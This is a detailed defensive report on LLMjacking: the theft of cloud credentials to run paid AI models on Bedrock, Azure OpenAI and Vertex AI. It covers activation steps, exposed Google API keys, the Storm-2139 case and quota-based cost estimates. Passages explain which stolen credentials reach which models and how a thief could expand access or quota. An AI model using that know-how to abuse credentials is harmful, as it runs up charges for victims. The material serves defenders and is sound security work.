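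In the Fortinet case, the intruder used a leaked long-lived AWS key and took out a new model subscription. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 4 September that Fortinet's research team, FortiGuard Labs, had detailed the attack. According to Red Sky Alliance, the key had administrator permissions. The intruder used it to create a new user, subscribed to one or more models through AWS Marketplace, and then called them.

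The intruder made the subscription requests separately, although Bedrock can now subscribe an account automatically on the first call. Perhaps the intruder's tools predated this change. Defenders can watch for such separate requests, which appear before the model charges begin. Red Sky Alliance adds that such attacks typically include creating a long-lived Bedrock key for the new user. Revoking the leaked administrator key would not remove that user or its credentials, so responders need to look for both.

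Defenders now get fewer warnings of this kind. Enabling a model used to involve a specific request that AWS recorded, and Permiso recommended treating that request as suspicious when it came from a long-lived key. AWS has retired the request, so alerts that depend on it will not fire in commercial regions. New Marketplace agreements and form submissions can still give warning, but for a model outside Marketplace, the first sign may be the model call.

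Red Sky Alliance advises looking for a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar network address, before acting on first-time Bedrock use. That is sensible where many teams experiment with AI. Google's stricter advice, to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident, seems better for the retailer's account, where nobody has a reason to use Bedrock. Waiting for a second sign there would give the thief more time to run up charges.

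### How the change affects each kind of credential

The old activation step restricted both keys that could only call models and developer identities that lacked permission to enable models, but it did little to restrict administrators.

| Stolen credential | Models within reach before the change | Models within reach now |
|---|---|---|
| Key that can only call models | Those already enabled in the account | Those sold outside Marketplace, and those to which the account has already subscribed |
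| Developer's identity | Those already enabled, and others if the developer could request access | Those sold outside Marketplace, and others if the developer has Marketplace permissions |
| Administrator's identity | Any model the account could obtain | Any model the account can obtain, usually with fewer steps |

The table applies only if no other rule blocks the calls, and it omits the short period when a call may succeed before its subscription is complete. Anthropic's form and the newer data settings still restrict access to Claude for anyone who cannot complete or avoid them.

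In the retailer's account, the effect of the change depends on the permissions of keys created for other purposes. A key without permission to call Bedrock was useless for LLMjacking before the change and still is. An administrator's key could already enable models, but the thief would have had to make an extra request that might have set off an alert. The change made keys more dangerous if they had permission to use Bedrock but not to enable models. An account that has never used Bedrock may have few such keys, though someone may have granted those permissions as part of a broad set.

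These keys are likely to be more common in accounts that do use Bedrock. Suppose a company enabled one inexpensive model in 2024 for its customer-service chatbot and gave the chatbot's key permission to call any model on Bedrock. The broad permission made little difference then because the other models were off. Since October 2025, the same key has been able to call models from all six providers outside Marketplace, up to the account's quotas.

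## Switching on models in Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI

Before anyone can call a model, someone still has to deploy it on Azure or activate Vertex AI in the Google Cloud project. AWS dropped its comparable step in October 2025. Both steps usually take minutes, and a thief can complete them only with a credential that has the right permissions.

### Resources and deployments on Azure

An Azure customer first creates a resource, an entry in the subscription with its own network address and keys. Inside the resource, the customer creates a deployment by choosing a model, a deployment type, a name and a share of the subscription's quota for that model. In the sample request that Microsoft (2026) published with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in November, the "model" field holds the name of the customer's deployment.

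Azure groups its services under "resource providers", and in a subscription that has never used AI, someone may first have to register the one for AI. A moderator on Microsoft Q&A, the company's public help forum, listed this among the things to check when a quota request stalls. Anyone who can create resources can normally register the provider too, so this extra step rarely stops a thief who could complete the other two steps.

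#### What a resource key reaches

A resource key can call only the deployments that already exist in its resource, so the charges someone could run up with it are easy to calculate. Suppose a company has deployed GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per minute. For ordinary prompts on its Global Standard deployment type, Microsoft charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With tokens split evenly between input and output, someone using the key at the full limit would run up $432 a day.

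Two features can expand the models a key can access. The model router is a deployment that sends each prompt to whichever of several models suits it, so one deployment can give access to more than one model. Microsoft also automatically replaces preview models with later versions in all existing deployments, so the model behind a key can change without any action by the owner.

#### What a management identity reaches

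The same company could lose far more if the thief stole an identity that can manage deployments. If the subscription has a quota of 1 million tokens per minute for each of the two GPT-6.2 models, the thief could raise the Sol deployment to its full quota and add a deployment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The thief could then run up $43,200 a day across the two models, a hundred times the exposure from the key. Other models, deployment types and regions would add to that. The quota is assumed but plausible, since Microsoft gives that much for GPT-5.4 on Tier 1, the lowest usage tier above the free one.

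The number of deployments matters much less than the number of models. A subscription can hold 30 resources per region and 32 standard deployments per resource, or 960 deployments in each region. But deployments of the same model and type in a region share one quota, so a thief gets no extra quota by creating more of them. If the owner has already assigned the whole quota, anyone who can manage the deployments can move some of it from one to another, so a thief with that access could leave the owner's programs with less.

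Management rights are common outside AI teams. Azure's general-purpose Contributor role lets its holder create nearly any kind of resource and read the keys of AI resources. If the retailer hosted its website on Azure, the tool that publishes new versions of the site might well have that role. Anyone who stole the tool's credential could create an AI resource in a subscription that had never contained one.

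Revoking that credential would not disable the new resource, because the resource has its own keys. Responders have to search every region for resources and deployments that nobody in the company recognises, since Microsoft offers the GPT-6.2 models in 28 regions.

### Azure's registration requirement

Azure OpenAI used to have a stronger control before these two steps. In mid-2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted the service to enterprise customers and partners that Microsoft had approved. Applicants filled in a form with the identifier of the subscription to be enabled, selected their intended uses and could use the service only for those. Microsoft vetted each application and decided at its sole discretion. Approval could take two days or more.

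Azure's registration requirement would have protected the retailer well. A thief in an unregistered subscription would have had to apply in the retailer's name and pass Microsoft's checks before anyone revoked the stolen credential. Anthropic's form on Bedrock offers weaker protection because submitting it gives immediate access. But Azure's registration did not protect customers Microsoft had already approved, and only those customers had keys that could be stolen.

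Microsoft later began requiring registration for particular models instead of the whole service. The exact date of the change is unclear. Microsoft still listed Azure OpenAI as a restricted service in July 2025, although such lists can be out of date. In September 2025, Microsoft required registration for the coding model gpt-5-codex, but automatically admitted customers it had already approved for a similar model such as gpt-5. One approval could therefore give access to later models too, both for the owner and for anyone who had stolen the owner's management credentials.

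By June 2026 the default had reversed. All Azure customers are now eligible for the models that Microsoft sells directly, except models it designates as "Limited Access". Customers also have to apply to turn off content filters or change Microsoft's abuse monitoring, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can do so, which means a thief inside the subscription can't simply switch that monitoring off.

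Microsoft kept the older system longer in Azure Government, its separate cloud for American public bodies. As of September 2025, Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* required customers to register every use and permitted only the uses listed on the form.

### Which Azure models still need approval

OpenAI's most capable general models no longer need registration on Azure. GPT-6 Astra was the last prominent one to launch with restricted access. On 3 September 2026, Microsoft began offering it only to customers in its Limited Access Program. By 14 September, Microsoft had revised the announcement, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model as generally available to all customers. The GPT-5.6 series had become generally available in July, and both GPT-6.2 models followed on 17 November.

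The clearest exception is computer-use-preview, an experimental model that operates a mouse and keyboard. In its May 2026 list of models, Microsoft required customers to apply separately for access, even if they already had access to other restricted models. Approved customers still had to create a deployment. In the same list, Microsoft limited o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to customers who had received access when it came out.

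These lists change quickly. In March 2026, a customer on Microsoft Q&A received an AI-generated answer saying that GPT-5.4 needed its own application. The answer is weak evidence, but if it was right, the restriction lasted only a few weeks, because the May list had no such requirement for GPT-5.4. Defenders should check a model's current entry before relying on registration to keep it off.

#### Quota as a second form of approval

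Even when a model is open to every customer, customers can't deploy it without quota. In the May list, only subscriptions in Tiers 5 and 6, the two highest usage tiers, had quota for GPT-5.5 by default. Customers in some of the other tiers had to request it. Microsoft may refuse requests from customers who are not using the quota they have, so a thief using an idle subscription would be less likely to get more.

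This arrangement protects a rarely used subscription better than one would expect from the open registration rule. If Microsoft applied it to GPT-6.2 Astra, the thief in the earlier example could still raise the Sol deployment to its full quota but could not add Astra without an approved request. The daily exposure would fall from $43,200 to $8,640. Large customers in the highest tiers would not have this protection.

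Quota also limits access to Claude on Azure. Anthropic's models are partner models, which customers buy by subscribing to a marketplace offer, and the Owner and Contributor roles include the permissions needed to do this. Microsoft doesn't allow these purchases on some kinds of Azure subscription, including student subscriptions and those that run on free credit. One customer with a suitable subscription reported on Microsoft Q&A that their Claude quota started at zero, and called the process of getting a first allocation a "catch-22". The moderator who mentioned resource providers wrote in March 2026 that only customers with certain enterprise agreements could get an increase. Two forum posts can't show how Microsoft treats every subscription, but they suggest that a thief would often find Claude harder to start using on Azure than on Bedrock.

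These barriers delay honest customers. In September 2025, a customer reported on Microsoft Q&A that they had waited four weeks without a decision on access to OpenAI's o1 models.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

The best-known theft of Azure OpenAI keys happened while Microsoft was still vetting every customer. In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to the complaint, the defendants had stolen API keys from several Microsoft customers, including American companies, and Microsoft had discovered the misuse in July 2024. The keys gave the defendants access to those customers' Azure OpenAI services, including the image generator DALL-E.

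In February 2025 Microsoft named the group Storm-2139 and identified four of the defendants, who it believed were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the group had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services and resold the access. Microsoft was mainly concerned with what the buyers made, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

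The case is consistent with the limits of a resource key, which can be used to generate images only if its owner has deployed an image model. A reseller who wants to offer DALL-E therefore needs keys from customers who have deployed it. By collecting keys from several companies, the group could get access to more models than a single key might allow. The registration requirement did not stop the group, because the victims had already met it.

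The bills in such a case need not be large. Microsoft's default quota for DALL-E 3 is six requests per minute, which allows 8,640 images a day if each request produces one. At OpenAI's list price of four cents for a standard image, that comes to about $346 a day. The quota therefore limits the bill but still permits thousands of harmful images, and a company that monitors only costs might take weeks to notice.

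### Activating Vertex AI in a project

Google Cloud users turn on Vertex AI mainly at the project level. They link the project to a billing account and then enable the Vertex AI API, which programs use to reach the models. Nobody at Google has to review the request, and the service normally starts within minutes.

The broad Owner and Editor roles include permission to enable services, as does a narrower role for managing services. The role that only allows a program to use Vertex AI does not include this permission, so a thief with only that role cannot enable or use Vertex AI in a project where it is off.

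Editor is the most important role for defenders to check. For years, Google Cloud automatically granted it to the default service account that a project's virtual machines use, and older projects may still have the grant. Someone who found a key for such an account on an old web server could enable Vertex AI and call it, even if nobody intended the server to use AI.

Turning on Vertex AI enables it for the whole project. If one team turns it on for an experiment and leaves it on, any credential in the project with permission to use Vertex AI can call Google's Gemini models from then on. On Azure, the same team would leave behind one deployment of one model. Turning Vertex AI off after the experiment blocks these calls again, except from credentials that can turn it back on.

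#### The extra step for Claude and other partner models

Google's own models need no further step, but many models from other companies do. In 2025, a customer who wanted Claude opened its page in Model Garden, the platform's catalogue, chose to enable it, supplied some business details and accepted the terms. Enabling it required a purchasing permission that ordinary use of Vertex AI does not need. According to Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Code, approval might take 24 to 48 hours. Google may have changed the details since, so defenders should check the model's current page before relying on an approval delay.

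As with subscriptions on Bedrock, this step protects a project mainly until someone completes it. After that, other identities in the project can call the model with ordinary permissions. A company that already uses Claude on Vertex AI therefore gets little protection from it. The retailer would get more, because a thief would have to activate the service and then enable Claude.

#### Everything allowed unless a policy forbids it

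Once the service is on, a project with no policy of its own and no inherited policy allows all models and all actions, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*. A company can change this default by writing an organisation-level policy.

The policy distinguishes three actions. "Predict" means calling a model that Google Cloud runs as a managed service, "tune" means adapting a model with further training, and "deploy" means setting up a model on machines that the customer rents. By default, the policy permits all three to anyone whose role allows them. The customer pays for rented machines by the hour, whether or not anyone sends a prompt, so a thief who deploys a large model can run up charges that no token quota would limit.

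In projects that belong to an organisation, Google Cloud blocks web search and structured outputs (replies in a fixed format that other programs can read) for partner models by default. An administrator can allow both features for a single model or for every model from one publisher. This requires permission to edit organisation policies, which an attacker with a developer's stolen identity would not normally have.

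This default does very little to reduce exposure, because someone with a stolen credential can still send Claude as many prompts as the quota permits, and a reseller does not need either feature. Google may have been more concerned about data than about bills, since a web search can send text from a company's prompts to outside services. The same kind of rule could keep expensive models off until an administrator allowed them, but Google Cloud has chosen not to use it that way.

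### The three platforms compared

GPT-6 Astra reached Azure and Bedrock in the same fortnight, but the two services treat an unused account differently. AWS announced on 8 September that customers could call the model directly through Bedrock's supported interfaces (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). On Azure, someone must first deploy the model in a subscription that has quota for it.

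For an administrator's credential, the difference is a few extra actions, each of which leaves a record that defenders can watch for. The difference is much larger for a credential that can call models but can't change settings (last row of the table). The table applies to the ordinary commercial clouds when the company has set no policy of its own.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI | Vertex AI |
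|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | Claude, on the older endpoint, until someone submits Anthropic's form; a few newer Claude models until someone changes a data setting | Every model, until someone creates a resource and a deployment | The whole service, until someone activates it in the project; then Claude and many other partner models, until someone accepts their terms |
| Who can switch it on | Anyone with permission to submit the form or change the setting; a first call starts other Marketplace models if the caller may subscribe | Anyone who can create resources and deployments, such as a Contributor | An Owner, an Editor or anyone else who can enable services; partner models also need a purchasing permission |
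| Whether a person must approve | Usually not, though AWS turns some new customers away | Not for most models; Microsoft must approve Limited Access models and requests for extra quota | Not for the service or Google's own models; approval for Claude could take a day or two in 2025 |
| What a model-only key reaches in an account that has never used AI | Models sold outside Marketplace, including those from Amazon, OpenAI and DeepSeek | Nothing, because there is no deployment to call | Nothing, because the service is off |

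## How enabling Gemini changed old Google API keys

Until June 2026, the Gemini API accepted almost any unrestricted API key from a project where someone had enabled it. Many of those keys were years old and visible in the source code of public web pages, where their owners had put them on Google's advice. If a company enabled the Gemini API for one experiment, anyone who found such a key in its website's source code might be able to run models at its expense. Enabling Vertex AI also affects a whole project, but callers still need an identity with permission to use it.

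### Keys that Google told developers to publish

A standard Google API key is a string beginning with "AIza" that identifies which project to charge for a request, but not who is making it. Google used the same format for Maps, Firebase (its toolkit for building apps) and Gemini, so nobody can tell from the string alone what a key can do.

Publishing Maps and Firebase keys was normal. A web page needs a key to load a map, and Google told developers to paste it into the page. Google still tells developers that they can include Firebase keys in their code, because separate security rules control who can read an app's data.

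An owner can limit a key in two ways. An API restriction lists the services the key may call, while an application restriction lists the websites, network addresses or mobile apps that may use it. Without an API restriction, a key works for every service enabled in its project, including any enabled later. Keys created in the Google Cloud console had no API restriction by default.

*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) describes how a developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it, and a colleague later enables the Gemini API in the same project for a prototype. The old key can then call Gemini, but Google warns neither of them. Anyone who copies the key can run up charges, use up the owner's quota and read files the owner has stored through the Gemini API.

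### Truffle Security's study

Leon's employer, Truffle Security, sells tools that search for exposed credentials. It scanned the November 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could access Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on the page used generative AI.

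Truffle checked the keys by asking the Gemini API for its list of models (Willison, 2026). A successful reply proves that the API accepted the key, but not that the project could run up a large bill, so the number of keys that could have caused serious losses is unknown.

Truffle's count also leaves out mobile apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that the security company Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, with more than 35,000 different keys in total. A key gave access to Gemini only if its project had enabled the service and the key's restrictions allowed it, so Quokka's figures don't measure how many keys were dangerous.

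Truffle had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, and Leon recommends its scanner, TruffleHog, at the end of his post. But Google asked for the full list of keys and began blocking them, which supports the main finding.

### Google's first ruling and its reversal

Truffle reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google ruled that the behaviour was intended. Truffle objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December, Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised its severity.

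Google shared a repair plan on 12 December and started to block the exposed keys from Gemini. In January 2026 it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential had gained permissions it should not have. Google was still working to fix the underlying cause on 2 February, and Truffle's 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February.

Google's first ruling had some basis, since unrestricted keys worked as documented and an owner who had limited a key to Maps would have been protected from every service Google added later. But Google had told owners that these keys were not secrets, left keys unrestricted by default, and sent no warning when a key gained access to Gemini. Leon argues that it is unrealistic to expect every developer to avoid a problem that Google's own engineers failed to avoid. That seems right, especially for small customers who had followed Google's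 instructions.

### Two customers' accounts

*Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by zanbezi on Google's developer forum, claims a loss of more than €54,000 through a Firebase browser key with no API restrictions. The project was over a year old and had used Firebase only to sign users in. The team then added a small text-generation feature and enabled Firebase AI Logic, which connects apps to Gemini.

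Soon afterwards, automated traffic arrived overnight. The team had set a budget alert at €80, but it came a few hours late, and by the time they reacted the bill was around €28,000. Delayed charges then took the total for the 13 hours past €54,000. According to zanbezi, Google's support staff treated the charges as valid and refused to adjust them. A Google employee replied on the forum and offered to have his team look at the case.

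The account is hard to reconcile with Firebase's documentation, which says that since May 2024 Firebase has restricted every new key it creates automatically. That month it also restricted the older keys it had created, though these kept access to any services already enabled in their projects. If Firebase created zanbezi's key, the key should have had restrictions. Another customer in the same discussion reports a Firebase key that was left out of the 2024 change, so Firebase may not have restricted every key it meant to.

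The second account, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), has more technical detail. In it, Lúcio describes charges of about $14,000 to his family's tyre shop in Brazil. The shop's website had run on Google Cloud since 2020, usually for about $44 a month. In June 2021 he created an unrestricted key for the site's map. On 27 December 2025 he enabled the Gemini API while using AI Studio, Google's tool for building with Gemini, to make an internal app for classifying tyres.

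By Lúcio's account, the new keys AI Studio created worked only with Gemini, but the old Maps key gained access to Gemini as well. More than five months later, someone made single test calls on 8 and 9 June 2026, then 104 test calls on 10 June. The main attack began three hours after that, with 515,226 calls in the first hour and 78,886 in the second. Based on Google Cloud's monitoring records, Lúcio attributes nearly all of these calls to the 2021 key.

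The charges average about 2.4 cents a call, far below the two dollars in the Jet Night case. Google charged the shop's card four times in 31 minutes, in amounts that rose from 2,000 to 20,000 reais. Lúcio says an automated warning about suspicious activity arrived two hours after the attack.

Both accounts are unverified claims by customers who have an obvious reason to blame the platform for their large bills, but they match the mechanism that Google had accepted as a bug. Truffle later relayed other customers' claims, including one of $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, but we can't tell from such reports how common these losses were.

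### The repair

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes how Google fixed the problem in stages. The table lists what each stage did not fix.

| Date | Change | Public keys that could still call Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Between late February and mid-June 2026 | The Cloud console requires at least one API restriction on each new key | Existing unrestricted keys |
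| 7 May 2026 | The Gemini API blocks unrestricted keys that have been dormant for a long time | Unrestricted keys in regular use |
| 19 June 2026 | The Gemini API refuses all unrestricted keys | Keys whose restrictions include the Gemini API |
| Planned for September 2026 | The Gemini API refuses all standard keys | Keys of the new type, if someone publishes one |

The block on dormant keys did not protect the tyre shop, whose key still worked on 10 June, nine days before the general cut-off. Google had also been searching for leaked keys and disabling them, but evidently missed a key the shop had used on its public website.

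Google confirmed after the June deadline that the Gemini API had stopped accepting unrestricted keys. This was the most important step for old Maps keys, because enabling Gemini in a project is no longer enough to give them access. An owner can still create the same problem by adding Gemini to the services that a public key may call.

Google's instructions for the deadline could lead an owner to leave Gemini enabled on a public key. Google told customers either to restrict their existing keys to the Gemini API or to create new ones. The first option suits a private key used only for Gemini. If the key is on a public web page with a map, restricting it to Gemini would stop the map from loading and leave a working Gemini key for anyone to copy. In its fuller documentation, Google says to leave Gemini off a key's list of allowed APIs when the key serves other products, and to create a separate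 key for Gemini.

In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a customer reports searching every project in the organisation without identifying the key that Google's warning referred to.

#### Whether Google refused all standard keys in September

Google is replacing standard keys with authorization keys, or auth keys, each of which belongs to a service account. Google handles each request under that account's identity, so an owner can control permissions more precisely. By default, auth keys work only with the Gemini API, and Google says it can stop leaked ones quickly. All new keys from AI Studio are now auth keys.

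It is unclear whether Google later refused the remaining standard keys. In early September, its documentation still described this as a future change. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a security vendor's guide updated on 29 November, mentions only the refusal of unrestricted keys. If Gemini calls have started failing, it advises developers to restrict the key or create a new one. Restricting a standard key would not help if Google refused all standard keys.

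The guide suggests that Google had not completed the last step by late November, but this is weak evidence because the guide may be out of date. Until Google confirms otherwise, defenders should assume that a public standard key can still call Gemini if its restrictions allow it.

The new auth keys also have drawbacks. In *Account only issues AQ. prefix keys*, a developer complains that the Gemini API rejected every auth key the account could create. Google also says that requests made with auth keys do not appear in its usage figures for service accounts. A security team that watches those figures for unusual activity would not see someone using a stolen auth key.

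#### The route through Firebase AI Logic

A public Firebase key can also reach Gemini through Firebase AI Logic, which passes requests from an app to the model. Firebase lists this service among those its public keys may need, so a correctly restricted key can still allow paid requests this way.

App Check, the safeguard here, tests whether a request comes from the genuine app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase planned to turn it on for AI Logic in all remaining projects on 2 November. Developers whose released apps lack App Check can delay this until 21 January 2027, but Firebase warns that their projects remain open to abuse in the meantime.

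### Limiting keys to named services

Enabling a service for a whole project can make every credential in that project more valuable to a thief, except those limited to named services. Bedrock's switch to automatic enablement had a similar effect on the chatbot key that could call any model.

The retailer would face the same problem if it moved its website to Google Cloud and added a map of its shops. A key restricted to Maps could not call Gemini, even if a developer enabled Gemini for a prototype. An unrestricted key was safe only as long as nobody in the project enabled Gemini, and the person who created the key might have left the company years before.

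In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin warns developers against adding extra services to a key in case they need them later. The console requires at least one restriction on a key, but it doesn't stop developers from adding services they don't need. Keys that Firebase creates can call 24 services, and Yankulin says most websites will not use most of them. He also recommends creating each key in a project used for nothing else. If the retailer's developer built the prototype in a new project, enabling Gemini there would not affect the map key.

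Application restrictions protect less well against deliberate theft. A website restriction checks the part of the request that names the page it came from, which a script can fake, according to Abbi Labs. Restrictions by network address are more useful for a key that only the company's own servers need. The list of permitted services matters most for a key that every visitor's browser must use.

Google's advice on what to do after a key leaks is inconsistent. In its checklist, Google tells owners to create a replacement key and update their programs before disabling the old one, which avoids an interruption. Yankulin, who works for Google, says to delete the leaked key first and notes that owners can restore it within 30 days. Deleting the key first is better if someone is already running up charges, because an outage on a small website is likely to cost less than leaving the key active.

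A key can keep incurring charges even after its owner deletes it. PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows* reports tests by the security company Aikido in which keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion. At the rate of the first hour of the tyre-shop attack, 23 minutes would allow nearly 200,000 more calls, costing about $4,700.

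## Rate quotas and how they rise

A thief with a working credential can spend only as fast as the platform serves requests, so the potential loss rises with the rate quota, which is measured in tokens per minute (TPM). Azure now raises quotas automatically as a customer's use grows. Google Cloud has stopped setting a fixed token limit for its newer Gemini models. AWS still sets fixed quotas for each account, and some new accounts start with a quota of zero.

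### Azure's move from two levels to seven tiers

Microsoft sets a separate quota for each combination of subscription, region, model and deployment type. The deployment type determines where Azure may process a request. Global Standard can use data centres anywhere in the world, while Data Zone Standard keeps requests within a zone such as the EU. A company with ten subscriptions has ten sets of quotas, and no quota covers the whole company.

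Pay-as-you-go customers used to have one of two quota levels, Default or Enterprise. In 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service quotas and limits* listed a quota of 10 million tokens per minute (TPM) for GPT-4o on Global Standard for customers with an enterprise agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini in 2025, Microsoft allowed Default customers 5 million TPM and Enterprise customers 150 million. Customers who outgrew the Default level had to request more quota and wait for a decision.

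Microsoft has since introduced seven levels, a Free Tier and Tiers 1 to 6. It assigns a customer's first tier based on current use and whether the customer has an enterprise agreement. No customer's quota fell, and customers kept any increases already approved. The table gives Microsoft's quotas for Global Standard deployments, in millions of TPM, from a list that covers models up to GPT-5.5.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
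|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 16 | 46 | 90 | 150 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 pro | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Tier 6 allows 225 million TPM for GPT-4.1 mini and 45 million for GPT-5. For GPT-4.1 mini, Tier 1 matches the old Default level and Tier 5 matches the old Enterprise level. The main change for such a model is that a subscription can now move from Tier 1 to Tier 5 in steps without anyone requesting an increase.

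GPT-4o's Data Zone quota rises from 300,000 TPM in Tier 1 to 15 million in Tier 6. At OpenAI's list prices, with tokens split evenly between input and output, this raises the daily exposure in one region from $2,700 to $135,000. For GPT-5.5, a subscription that moves from Tier 4 to Tier 5 goes from no quota to 10 million TPM.

Batch jobs, which Azure processes in the background, have a separate quota on the number of tokens waiting in the queue. For GPT-5, Microsoft allows 200 million queued tokens by default, 5 billion for enterprise customers and 50 million for subscriptions that pay monthly by credit card. Defenders who add up only the per-minute quotas will miss what a thief could spend on batch jobs.

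### Automatic upgrades on Azure

Microsoft bases automatic upgrades mainly on the trend in a customer's use of all Foundry models. If the current tier starts to limit that use, the system moves the customer to the next one. Microsoft also considers payment history and any enterprise agreement. It does not say how much use triggers an upgrade or how long it must last, so an owner can't predict when exposure will rise.

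Customers can opt out and stay in their current tier however much they use. The opt-out is a preview feature, which Microsoft may change or remove. Customers set it through Azure's management API, and Microsoft directs them to the same API to check their tier. A small company that manages Azure only through the web portal may therefore not know its tier.

Microsoft offers the opt-out because some customers use quotas to control their bills. It says this "isn't the Azure best practice" and refers them to its cost management tools. That is reasonable budgeting advice, but a quota limits a thief's usage within a minute, which a budget alert can't do. A company with steady use loses little by opting out, and its exposure then stays at the level it last calculated.

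The opt-out works best against a thief who has only a resource key. A thief who can manage the subscription might be able to opt back in, although Microsoft's criteria for an upgrade would still apply.

### Shared capacity on Vertex AI

Google Cloud used to give each customer a fixed quota for Gemini models and review requests to raise it. For newer models, it replaced this with dynamic shared quota. In a 2025 description, Google Cloud said it would serve requests for as long as it had capacity, "without any preset quota limit". Each organisation had a threshold in tokens per second, but requests above it only lost priority.

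The current system, Standard pay-as-you-go, keeps the shared capacity and adds usage tiers based on the organisation's recent spending. An earlier 2026 version had three tiers, with the highest starting at $2,000, and Google Cloud has since added a fourth.

| Tier | Spending over 30 days | Threshold for Gemini Pro and Argon models | Threshold for Gemini Flash models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 to $250 | 500,000 TPM | 2 million TPM |
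| 2 | $250 to $2,000 | 1 million TPM | 4 million TPM |
| 3 | $2,000 to $50,000 | 2 million TPM | 10 million TPM |
| 4 | Over $50,000 | 10 million TPM | 50 million TPM |

These thresholds set priority and don't cap usage. If a thief sends 5 million TPM to Gemini 4 Argon through a Tier 1 organisation, ten times the threshold, Google Cloud may serve all of it when there is spare capacity. When demand is high, Google Cloud limits the excess before it limits traffic within other customers' thresholds. Each model has its own threshold, so the thief could also use several models at once.

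Defenders therefore can't use these numbers as a maximum in the exposure formula. For Gemini on Vertex AI, the maximum depends on how much free capacity Google Cloud has, which customers can't know in advance. The earlier documentation gave a fixed limit of 30,000 requests per minute, but the newer version omits it, so defenders should no longer count on it.

The lowest tier starts at $10 of spending, so an organisation that has never used Vertex AI falls below it. Google Cloud publishes no threshold for such an organisation and may give all its traffic low priority, but the published rules would not stop a thief from using spare capacity.

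#### Fixed quotas for Claude

The tiers apply only to Google's own models. In 2025, Google Cloud still used fixed quotas for Claude, set for each model in each region and counted in requests and tokens per minute. The values differed between customers. If Google Cloud has kept this arrangement, the exposure formula works normally for Claude, and an owner can find the numbers on the project's quota page. A company may therefore find its Vertex AI bill easier to predict with Claude than with Gemini, even at a higher price per token.

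### Bedrock's account quotas

AWS sets Bedrock quotas for each account, model and region. On the main endpoint, bedrock-runtime, a single tokens-per-minute (TPM) quota covers input and output. Some models also have a limit on requests per minute, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

AWS can raise a default quota for all customers at once. *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) announced in February that the GovCloud default had increased 25-fold to 5 million tokens per minute, matching the commercial regions. This is ten times the Claude 2 quota that Sysdig used for its 2024 estimate. At the commercial price of $3 per million input tokens, the increase raised a customer's exposure for that one model from $864 to $21,600 a day in each GovCloud region, whether or not the customer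 wanted more capacity.

Bedrock also has a daily quota. An earlier edition of AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes one for each model, set by default to 1,440 times the per-minute quota. This adds no further restriction, because a caller who stays within the per-minute quota can't exceed it. The newer edition describes a single daily quota for all supported models in a region, with token counts that AWS estimates from its prices. Customers can look up the quota's value in their accounts. Depending on that value, it could reduce exposure considerably, because it would limit total use across models, as a spending cap does.

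#### How output tokens count

For some models, Bedrock deducts several tokens from the quota for each output token. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* lists these deduction rates for bedrock-runtime.

| Model | Quota used by one output token |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and earlier versions | 5 tokens |
| Claude 4.8 | 15 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 | 10 tokens |
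| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 10 tokens |
| Most other models | 1 token |

AWS bills for the tokens a customer actually uses. If a customer sends Claude Sonnet 4 a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 100-token reply, AWS deducts 1,500 tokens from the quota but charges for 1,100.

These rates lower the exposure for Claude and make it easier to calculate. Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An output token therefore costs five times as much as an input token, and it also uses five times as much quota. A quota of 5 million TPM allows 5 million input tokens a minute or 1 million output tokens. Any mix that uses the full quota costs $15 a minute, so a thief could spend $21,600 a day.

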